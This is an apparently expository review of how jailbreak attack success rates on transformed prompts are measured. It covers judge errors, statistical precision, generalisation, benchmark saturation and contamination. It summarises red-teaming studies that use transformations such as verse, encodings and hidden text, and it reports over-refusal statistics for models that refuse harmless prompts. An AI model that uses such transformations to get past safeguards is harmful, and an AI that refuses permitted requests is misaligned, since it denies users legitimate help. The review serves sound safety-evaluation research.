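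Removing disputed cases can make judges appear to agree more than they do. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven judges label about 563,000 responses. The judges' agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several judges, was only 0.23. It rose to 0.805 after the researchers discarded the 45% of responses on which the judges were most divided. The researchers did this to get cleaner training data, but testing judges only on the remaining responses would make them look more reliable than they are.

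Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two model judges rating responses to jailbreak prompts agreed with each other (kappa 0.84) more than they agreed with people (0.59 and 0.69). Schwinn and colleagues found some prompts on which their judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. A panel of judges may therefore add little protection if its members have similar weaknesses.

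### Seven judges on transformed Chinese prompts

The most direct evidence on transformations comes from the Chinese benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026. They tested seven safety classifiers on 35,508 responses to transformed prompts. About 20.1% of the responses were harmful according to the reference labels. The last column of the table shows the ASR that each judge would have produced, calculated by applying the judge-error formula to that rate.

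| Judge | TPR | FPR | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, uncertain cases counted as harmful | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard, uncertain cases counted as safe | 45% | 7% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 16% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |

The same responses would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 7% with one judge and 64% with another. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the reference rate, but only because its mistakes offset each other. It missed more than a third of the harmful responses, and 44% of the responses it flagged were harmless. With Qwen3Guard, the ASR changes by 9 percentage points depending only on how uncertain verdicts are counted.

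Yang and colleagues also report that judges disagreed with the reference labels more often after transformation in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and topic. This is weaker evidence of unreliable judging than it seems, because the share of responses labeled harmful also rose, from about 2% for base prompts to 20% for transformed prompts. The disagreement rate of a judge that called every response safe would rise by the same amount.

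The results for individual transformations are more convincing evidence that judging errors change with the transformation. The two that hid text within the structure of a passage produced the highest rates of harmful responses, 91% and 70% on average, but no judge caught more than 26% of the harmful responses to either. For the more effective one, even the best judge would have given an ASR of at most 33%. Two transformations that broke up the text caused the opposite error. The median judge flagged 42% and 32% of the harmless responses to them as harmful.

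The measured size of the judges' errors depends partly on the reference labels. Three strong models labelled each response, and a fourth reviewed their disagreements. Experts checked 20% of the unanimous cases and 40 to 80% of the others, so mistakes that the models shared could have survived. The labels also follow a company's internal policy, while each judge received its own recommended input format. Under that policy, a faithful translation of a harmful statement is harmful, even if the statement only praises smoking. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* would count refusing such a task as over-refusal. Some of the harm that the judges "missed" may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

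### What a study should report about its judge

A reader first needs to know which judge was used and what instructions it was given, because both can change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge labelled responses from six models to 400 HarmBench prompts. The share of responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 (2024), depending on the version, but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't tell which version was most accurate, but suggests that benchmarks report a range over several wordings. Two recent judge models also disagreed in *MultiBreak* (2026), giving ASRs about 30% apart for the same two models.

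The study should also report the judge's TPR and FPR on a sample of responses that people have labelled. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each model and attack method. For a transformed benchmark, that means separate rates for the plain prompts and for each transformation. Breaking the rates down by topic is also useful, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

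The sample has to include responses that the judge rated safe, or nobody can estimate how much harm the judge missed. The labels have to describe the responses. Jeon and colleagues instead scored their judges against labels for the prompts, so a judge that correctly rated a refusal safe could be marked wrong because the request was harmful.

With both error rates, researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

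$$\hat a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the invented verse example, this gives (28.3 − 25)/(90 − 25), or about 5%, and the false effect disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a human-labelled sample to correct scores, and reporting confidence intervals that reflect uncertainty in both that sample and the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers should say whether a score is corrected, and should not apply error rates measured on one model to another without justification.

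The correction is unreliable when the judge performs close to chance. If the TPR is 55%, the FPR 45% and the ASR 47%, the estimated true rate is 20%, but if the FPR were really 43%, the estimate would be 33%. Measuring an FPR that precisely takes thousands of labelled responses, so it may be simpler to have people judge the test responses themselves.

Researchers should report how many responses the judge couldn't classify and how they counted those responses. Yang and colleagues propose that a report on a judge include this information at a minimum, along with the judge's error rates and the treatment of uncertain verdicts. For difficult transformations, such as translation into a language the model handles poorly, unclassified responses can change the ASR as much as harmful ones do.

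## How far can results on transformed prompts be generalised?

Even if the judge makes no errors, generalising an attack success rate (ASR) to a wider target population requires an inference. How well a study supports that inference depends on how the researchers chose their cases and how many of those cases are independent.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat every ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers must state what counts as a harmful response, which range of requests they mean, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. Two ASRs support a conclusion about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions.

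One condition, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be comparable. A medical trial would fail it by comparing the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the old one. Adding patients would not help, because the two figures would still measure different things. The other condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR must be a sound estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure. This condition fails if the test prompts don't represent the requests in question, or if the judge makes more errors on one model or form of prompt than on another.

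Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee either condition, and it isn't always necessary. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it can apply one definition of toxicity to both.

Results from different versions of the same benchmark are not always comparable. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, attacks lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In version 1.0, they lowered it by 7.57 points. The models, base prompts, attacks and judges had all changed between versions, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns readers not to take the smaller figure as direct evidence that models have become safer.

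### The best of many attempts

Counting a request as a success if any of several attempts works changes the quantity. At a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent tries, the number in the mismatched comparison of two attacks described earlier, is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98$$

An ASR of 1% from single tries and an ASR of 98% from the best of 392 tries can therefore describe the same behaviour. Researchers can't convert one figure into the other using only the average across requests. Suppose two models each have a single-try ASR of 10%. The first has a 10% chance of complying on each try, whatever the request, while the second always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. With 50 tries per request, the first model's ASR rises to 99.5% and the second's stays at 10%.

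If transformed prompts are tried many times, the untransformed prompts they are compared with should be tried equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 untransformed prompts to Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 times each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier study tested 17 attack methods on the same model and also counted a prompt as a success if any of about 50 tries worked. The best method reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. Most of the attacks apparently did no better than repeating untransformed prompts, although the two studies used different judges and many of the prompts were too mild to count as harmful.

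Choosing among transformations has a similar effect. After testing five forms of each prompt, researchers can report the average ASR, the ASR of the most effective form, or the union rate. Like the union rate, the ASR of the most effective form usually rises with the number of forms. Chance also inflates this figure if researchers use the same prompts to select the form and measure its ASR. If five forms all had a true ASR of 50%, and researchers tested each on a separate set of 100 prompts, the highest of the five results would average about 56%.

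An attack version chosen for its high success rate may have scored well partly by luck, and testing it on new prompts removes that effect. MLCommons compared different versions of each attack on about 15 development prompts, kept the versions with the highest success rates, and left those prompts out of the benchmark. The benchmark's results still describe the most effective known versions of the attacks, so they are not averages for attacks of each kind.

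### Four directions of generalisation

Psychologists and education researchers use generalizability theory to study how far a score carries over to other conditions they would consider equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models, explains that researchers must decide whether to treat the cases they tested as fixed or as a random sample from a larger group. If they treat the models as fixed, for example, their conclusion covers only those models.

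Results on transformed prompts could generalise to other requests, models, writers or transformations. The table compares hand-written poems with a whole benchmark that a language model converted to verse.

| Generalising to other | Twenty hand-written poems | 1,200 benchmark prompts converted to verse |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 requests, chosen by the poets | 1,200 requests, chosen by an outside organisation |
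| Models | Depends on the models tested | Depends on the models tested |
| Writers | A few people with their own skills | One model following a repeatable procedure |
| Transformations | Verse only | Verse only |

Transforming the whole benchmark rather than a small sample helps most with generalising across requests, because requests can differ greatly in how often they succeed. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model to attack results and estimated that, after allowing for the target model, attack strategy and topic, the standard deviation between prompts was 1.92 on the log-odds scale. If a typical prompt succeeded 50% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation above it would succeed 87% of the time, and one below it 13%. With only 20 requests, the average success rate therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

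A benchmark's requests still come from one group of developers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on every combination of the prompts and judging methods from five benchmarks. Although all five benchmarks draw on the usage policies of major AI providers, the share of unsafe responses typically varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when only the prompts changed. A result on 1,200 AILuminate prompts therefore supports conclusions about requests like those in AILuminate, but generalising to all harmful requests requires evidence from several benchmarks.

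Automatic conversion also means that the result no longer depends on one poet's talent, and other researchers can repeat the procedure if they have the instructions. But if a single model converts all the prompts, the result still depends on how that model writes.

### Counting forms of one request as separate prompts

Suppose researchers put each of 1,200 base prompts into five forms, which gives 6,000 prompts. A request that gets a harmful response in one form is more likely to get one in another, so the 6,000 results contain less information than results from 6,000 unrelated requests.

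Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each base prompt has $m$ forms, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for different forms of the same prompt, then

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $n_{\text{eff}}$ the number of unrelated prompts that would give the same precision. With five forms and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 6,000 prompts are worth about 2,000. The next table gives the result for other correlations, with the 95% margin of error for an ASR of 50%.

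| Correlation | Design effect | Effective prompts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3,000 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |
| 1 | 5 | 1,200 | ±2.8 points |

A correlation of 0.5 between results for the original and transformed prompts is realistic for mild rewording. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini, the results for the English and Chinese versions of 370 prompts had a correlation of about 0.66. The correlation would probably be lower for transformations that change the prompt more.

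Each additional form of a prompt adds less information than the one before. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated measurements of one item, if their correlation is $\rho$, cannot be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent measurements. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two per base prompt, so a hundred forms of each of the 1,200 prompts would be worth at most 2,400 unrelated prompts.

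Studies of ability tests have found losses of this kind in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed results from Anthropic's models on a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, a structure close to that of a transformed benchmark. Allowing for the repeated questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. The loss was even greater in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the test gave only as much precision as about 130 independent questions. Allowing for this increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

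Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time. The simple formula, using a correlation estimated from other questions, predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation on new questions. The measured increase was 3.5-fold, so the effective number of prompts is an approximation. A fuller formula that allowed for the limited pool of templates predicted the increase almost exactly.

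Researchers who transform a whole benchmark avoid the worst of this loss of precision because they keep all of its base prompts. Applying 60 transformations to 20 requests would also produce 1,200 prompts, but the results would be much less precise than those from 1,200 different requests in one form.

### New transformations: a sample of five

The figure of 2,000 effective prompts applies to conclusions about the five forms in the test. For conclusions about untried transformations, the sample size is five, however many prompts each form has.

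The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark shows how little five can settle. The ASRs for its five styles, which ranged from about 37% to 65% around an average of 55%, imply a standard deviation between styles of roughly 12 percentage points. If the five were a random sample of similar styles, the 95% margin of error for the average of all such styles would be

$$2.78\times\frac{12}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 15\text{ points}$$

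where 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only five cases. A prediction for a single new style would be wider still, from below 20% to above 90%.

Even these ranges are too optimistic, because the styles were not a random sample. People who design adversarial tests choose transformations they expect to work, and nobody has a complete list to sample from. The choice of transformation family can determine the result: in SORRY-Bench, encodings and persuasion had opposite effects on GPT-4o.

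Testing only one transformation gives no information about how much results would differ under others. Qiu found a similar problem when selecting 40 programming tasks from a single software project. A standard method for estimating uncertainty from those tasks gave 95% intervals that never contained the true score for the full set. Using results from earlier tests on many projects gave much better intervals. Researchers who have tested only prompts rewritten as verse could likewise use results on other transformations to estimate the uncertainty of a broader claim.

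Benchmark developers can also make their selection of attacks easier to judge by classifying them. MLCommons sorts single-message attacks into eight categories and 17 more specific mechanisms, and it implemented at least one mechanism from every category. Average rates of unsafe responses ranged from 12.0% to 35.7% across the categories with results. Readers can see which kinds of attack the overall average covers, but the classification was built from known attacks, so the average may not hold for new ones.

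### How far results carry over to other models

MLCommons chose its models by a published rule, taking the most downloaded open models that met its criteria, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. This rule prevents researchers from picking the weakest models, but the overall result still depends on how many models of each size are tested. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attacks lowered the share of safe responses by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models. The average drop across all eight models was 7.57 points, which implies an average of about zero for the five larger ones. With five smaller models and three larger ones, the same group averages would have given an overall drop of about 13 points.

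MLCommons had used one of the smaller models to choose the most effective versions of the attacks, which may have made that model look more vulnerable. The test included no closed commercial models, so it gives little basis for conclusions about them.

Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing few models. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 independent groups for standard methods of handling clustered data. It reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, statistical tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

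A study of only a few models may not show whether a combined safety score ranks models reliably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected more than 60,000 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It estimated the reliability of ranking models by a combined score at 0.251, on a scale from 0 (not at all reliable) to 1 (perfectly reliable), with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The average also hid opposite effects. For example, when software split each task among several copies of a model, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy test and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

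Conclusions about models at the extremes of a safety ranking may generalise better than those about other models. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's tests, one version of Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest of the 13 models whichever prompts and judging method they used, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking.

### Why pairing each prompt with its original helps

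The correlation between forms makes an overall average less precise, but it makes the difference between two forms more precise. If $A$ is the result for a transformed prompt and $B$ the result for its original, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term is positive when the same requests tend to fail in both forms. Subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation that comes from some requests being easier to refuse than others.

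When Zhou and colleagues translated the 370 prompts into Chinese, GPT-4o mini's attack success rate rose by 5.9 percentage points. Pairing each prompt with its translation gives a margin of error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 points if the English and Chinese prompts are treated as unrelated samples. Without pairing, the researchers would have needed more than 1,000 prompts in each language to be equally precise.

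Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives a half.)

Pairing each transformed prompt with its original improves precision less when hardly any of the originals get a harmful response. If the rate of harmful responses rises from 4% to 55%, pairing can reduce the variance of the estimated rise by at most 13%.

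A paired comparison gives strong evidence of how a particular transformation affected a particular model's responses to particular requests. But a study that tests five transformations still has a sample of only five from which to generalise to other transformations.

### What a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what can be concluded when a model gives no harmful response to any prompt in a test. Kaur works at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, but readers can check the main results by hand, using mathematics that Kaur describes as elementary.

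The $3/n$ rule for the 95% upper limit on the failure rate $p$ is an approximation. The exact limit comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent prompts, to 5%. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, it is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/520}\approx 0.57\%$$

or about one in 174, although AdvBench's near-duplicates make the real limit higher.

The upper limit that a test places on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those tested, so finding no failures on plain requests does not limit how often the model might fail on requests written in verse.

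Kaur also asks when a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. To answer this, Kaur compares two possible models, one with half the failure rate of the other, and calculates how much each result should change the odds between them. This table applies the calculation to 520 independent prompts. The last column gives the number of failure-free prompts needed to favour the safer model by 10 to 1.

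| Failure rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 | Prompts needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the less safe model | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the less safe model | 46,049 |

One failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the higher failure rate is about 0.13%, or one in 750. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate and weaker below it. In the first row, even one failure favours the safer model, because a model that failed 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average.

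A benchmark the size of AdvBench, with 520 prompts, can provide useful evidence of safety when failures are common, but not when they are rare. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. The boundary between common and rare depends on the comparison, such as whether one model is twice or ten times as safe as another. A failure that researchers can reproduce also proves that the model can give the harmful response, a possibility that passing every prompt would not rule out.

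A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the test would probably have exposed an unsafe model. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by 9. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. A high ASR is therefore not enough to make a transformation a good test of safety. Researchers also need to know how often it succeeds against models they consider acceptable.

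The number of trials has to match the kind of evidence. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The count can also be confusing when researchers sample several responses to each prompt. For Claude 2, in 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed, but not the chance that a user would receive a harmful response.

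### How close benchmarks are to real requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning or wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the user messages. The benchmarks don't represent ordinary use.

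Ordinary messages cover everything from cooking to programming, so any collection of crime-related requests would look different from them. Comparing the benchmarks with ordinary messages also can't show whether they resemble what attackers send. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against. The study compared only untransformed prompts. Requests rewritten as verse are presumably further from ordinary use, but they may be closer to what a determined attacker would try.

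Results also depend on the mix of topics. For each category of request, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplied the share that models didn't refuse by how common the category was in a collection of real conversations. Refusal rates were similar for sexual content and for violence and extremism, but the estimated frequency of unrefused requests was about ten times higher for sexual content because users asked for it much more often. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts in each category can't show this difference. Risk also depends on severity, since one useful answer about a weapon could do more damage than many milder answers.

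## Does a transformed benchmark stay informative once developers know it?

A developer can download a public benchmark, find the prompts a model fails on, and train the next model to refuse them. The score will improve, even if the new model handles other harmful requests no better than before. Transformed benchmarks have the same problem, because developers can train on published transformations as easily as on published requests.

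### When nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets a nearly perfect score. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that average scores on widely used safety tests have reached at least 99% in one collection of benchmarks and 97.5% in another. Small differences at this level are mostly due to chance. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of requests like those in SORRY-Bench. On its 440 base prompts, they will average about four failures and two failures, so the safer model will sometimes get the worse score.

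Developers replace saturated tests with harder ones. OpenAI did so after its standard safety tests had become relatively saturated, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions meant to override the ones a model should follow. GPT-6 Astra already scores 99.99% on a newer prompt injection test.

### When test material enters training

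Contamination occurs when test material enters a model's training data. In a mathematics test, it can let a model recall an answer without solving the problem. Contamination is harder to define for refusal, because a responsible developer should train a model to resist known attacks. This training may make the model safer, but it changes what the benchmark score means.

A model can be trained on a transformed benchmark's requests but not its transformations, or vice versa. The table shows what a good score is evidence of in each case.

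| | Transformation used in training | New transformation |
|---|---|---|
| **Request used in training** | The model learned its training examples | The model refuses a familiar request in an unfamiliar form |
| **New request** | The model refuses unfamiliar requests in a familiar form | The model refuses unfamiliar requests in an unfamiliar form |

Researchers have already used SORRY-Bench as training data. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other, an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a defender that learns to refuse them. They first trained the attacker on SORRY-Bench's base prompts and their transformed versions, along with reasoning written by another model to connect each pair. The attacker then rewrote 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, another public collection. The researchers trained the defender on these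 rewritten prompts, alternating with further training of the attacker.

The defender therefore never trained directly on SORRY-Bench, but it trained against an attacker that had learned all 20 of the benchmark's transformations. A good score on the transformed version of SORRY-Bench would be evidence that the defender could refuse new requests in familiar forms, but much weaker evidence about other transformations. SORRY-Bench is not among the main tests that Wen and colleagues report, so they don't present such a score as evidence of general safety.

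Their other results suggest that the training carried over only partly to unfamiliar attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, fell from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest, a public set of disguised harmful prompts. Five automated attack methods succeeded on 44% to 75% of HarmBench requests before the training and still succeeded on 11% to 55% afterwards.

Those two sets of results also had different judges. GPT-4o judged the automated attacks, while Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the rewards during training, judged WildGuardTest. A defender trained this way may learn to get high scores from Qwen3Guard in particular, so contamination can affect the judge as well as the prompts.

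Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the defender only on plain harmful prompts, with no attacker. On disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, its attack success rate was 12.7%, lower than the full method's 19.8%. But it answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, compared with 96.8% for the full method and 99.2% for the original model. XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, would not have revealed this problem, because the model answered 99.6% of its harmless prompts.

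### Building a new benchmark from known attacks

One response to saturation and contamination is to make the benchmark renewable, so that researchers can replace its prompts cheaply. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, do this in four steps:

1. They take the 200 standard HarmBench requests as base prompts.
2. They run existing attack methods on four small open models from 2023 and 2024, called development models, to produce a large pool of transformed prompts.
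3. They record which prompts work on the development models and use those results to select 500 prompts.
4. They send the same 500 prompts to other models, which had no part in the selection.

They judge the resulting benchmark by three criteria. Effectiveness is the average ASR across the tested models. Separability is the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Diversity is measured by the share of the 200 requests that the benchmark includes and by the union rate, averaged over models.

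The table gives the results for attacks that use a single message. With ten tested models, there are 45 pairs to compare.

| Prompts | Mean ASR | Pairs separated | Mean union rate | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, untransformed | 18.4% | 34 | 18.4% | 100% |
| Random selection from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 66.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that worked on the most development models | 81.8% | 32 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
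| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 | 85.4% | 100% |
| Combination of the last two rules | 80.3% | 34 | 81.0% | 100% |

The prompts with the highest attack success rate (ASR) were the least useful for distinguishing between models, and the randomly selected prompts were the most useful. When most prompts work on most models, the models' scores are close together, just as they are when nearly every model passes.

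To test stability, Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark without any of the prompts in the first and compared the two rankings of models. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.822, so only four of the 45 pairs changed order. Removing the Llama or Gemma models from the development set also barely changed the scores of other models from the same family. However, the paper is inconsistent about how widely the prompts work. It states that every tested model had an ASR above 60%, but one of its tables gives 7.0% for a version of Llama 3 8B.

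The method generates new wording for the prompts but keeps the same 200 requests and attack methods. If developers train against those attacks, a regenerated benchmark will probably become easier too, and researchers will have to add new attacks. In the paper's tests, adding attack methods and development models raised the attack success rate.

### Is this selection cherry-picking?

Zhang and colleagues select prompts on some models and test them on others, which keeps lucky successes out of the final score. The selected prompts are still stronger than average, with an attack success rate 29 percentage points higher than that of prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

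The 81.8% is the success rate of prompts that had already worked on other models, which is roughly what an attacker with a list of proven prompts could expect. Citing it as the usual success rate of these attacks would be cherry-picking. The paper reports both the selection rule and the 53.1% result for random selection, so readers can see the difference. Even the lower figure doesn't describe attacks in general, because the researchers chose recent, widely used methods.

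A low ASR is the correct result if the models are safe, although Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark that exposes few weaknesses is unreliable. If researchers treat a high ASR as a mark of quality and choose the prompts for each new edition by their success rate, the ASR may stay high even while models improve. To measure progress, they would need to run the old and new editions on some of the same models.

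### Do fixed tests predict results on new prompts?

Deniz and colleagues compared fixed tests with newly written prompts on 24 models. A language model wrote 830 of the harmful prompts from records of real incidents involving AI, and the researchers made another 938 with eight operations that change a prompt's surface form. As in Jailbreak Distillation, they used other models to select difficult prompts that separated safer models from less safe ones. Across three independent runs of the whole process, about 97% of model pairs kept the same order.

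The fixed benchmark for comparison was aiXamine, the same research group's collection of safety tests, which averages nine tests into one score. This table shows how well each test predicted the ranking on the new prompts.

| Fixed test | What it measures | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Refusal | 0.658 |
| WildGuard | Refusal | 0.636 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Refusal | 0.540 |
| Simple Safety | Refusal | 0.448 |
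| Anthropic Red Team | Refusal | 0.398 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Refusal | 0.366 |
| Llama Guard 1 | Refusal | 0.185 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harmful language in the response | −0.164 |
| Perspective API | Harmful language in the response | −0.233 |
| Average of the seven refusal tests | | 0.670 |
| Average of all nine tests | | −0.016 |

Llama Guard 1 and the two tests of harmful language did not predict the new ranking, since none of their correlations is distinguishable from zero. The seven refusal tests together predicted it fairly well, putting about five in six pairs of models in the same order. They did about equally well on the prompts written from incidents (0.732) and on those with a changed surface form (0.735). Fixed refusal tests can therefore still indicate which models are safer.

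The fixed tests were much less informative about how safe a model is. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, scored 93.8% on the fixed tests and 51.7% on the new prompts. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 93.1% to 55.5%. Contamination could explain part of such a drop, but so could the selection of difficult prompts, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

Deniz and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlation for the overall score to averaging tests that measure different things. Saturation probably made the problem worse, because when most models score above 90% on most tests, a single test with a wide spread can determine the ranking. The Qwen 3.5 models scored only about 42% on OpenAI Moderation, which alone lowers their nine-test average by more than six points. Deniz and colleagues say these models refuse so often that they produce little text to score, but this explanation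 is hard to follow because a refusal should contain nothing harmful.

The near-zero correlation also depends on the five Qwen 3.5 models, which ranked between 20th and 24th on the fixed tests and between third and sixth on the new prompts. The published ranks of all 24 models give a correlation of about −0.10, which rises to about 0.26 without those five. On a subset of ten models that included none of the five, the new results had a correlation of 0.467 with the overall aiXamine score and 0.600 with the average score from HELM Safety, an independent collection of tests.

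The exact safety rates are also uncertain. The main results give Gemma 3 27B a safety rate of 85.5%, but the paper's later comparison of judges gives 13.5% for the same model and judge. In that comparison, the average safety rate across models was 75% with the main judge and 96% with Llama Guard 4, although the two judges ranked the models similarly.

### Higher safety scores and more over-refusal

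Deniz and colleagues also generated harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, was 0.836). The Qwen 3.5 models were safe on 98% to 99% of the harmful prompts but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash answered every harmless prompt but was safe on little more than half of the harmful ones.

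The link is not inevitable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was safe on 93.2% of the harmful prompts and answered 96.8% of the harmless ones.

Known over-refusal tests varied in how well they predicted these results. OR-Bench's correlation with the new over-refusal ranking was 0.596, while XSTest's was −0.163, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### How developers and MLCommons test refusal now

Developers now rely heavily on private tests. MLCommons offers a transformed version of its AILuminate benchmark. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers text prompts and text responses. The table compares these tests.

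| Test | Prompts | Score | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Production Benchmarks | Private, modelled on difficult user conversations | Share of responses within policy | Scores |
| OpenAI, static jailbreaks | Private and fixed, written by attacker models | Share of attacks refused | Scores with confidence intervals |
| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Written during the test by attackers that adapt to each response | Share of cases with no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts | Scores |
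| Anthropic, single-turn requests | Harmful and harmless requests | Harmless response rate and over-refusal rate | Scores |
| MLCommons, version 0.5 | AILuminate prompts, plain and with publicly known attacks | Difference between the two safety scores | Scores without the models' names |
| MLCommons, version 1.0 | 264 AILuminate practice prompts, plain and with private attacks | Change in the share of safe responses | Scores, selection rules and attack categories |

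OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also advises against comparing scores between system cards, because its policies, judges and prompts change. Outsiders who want to track progress therefore have to rely on the scores for earlier models that OpenAI includes in each new card.

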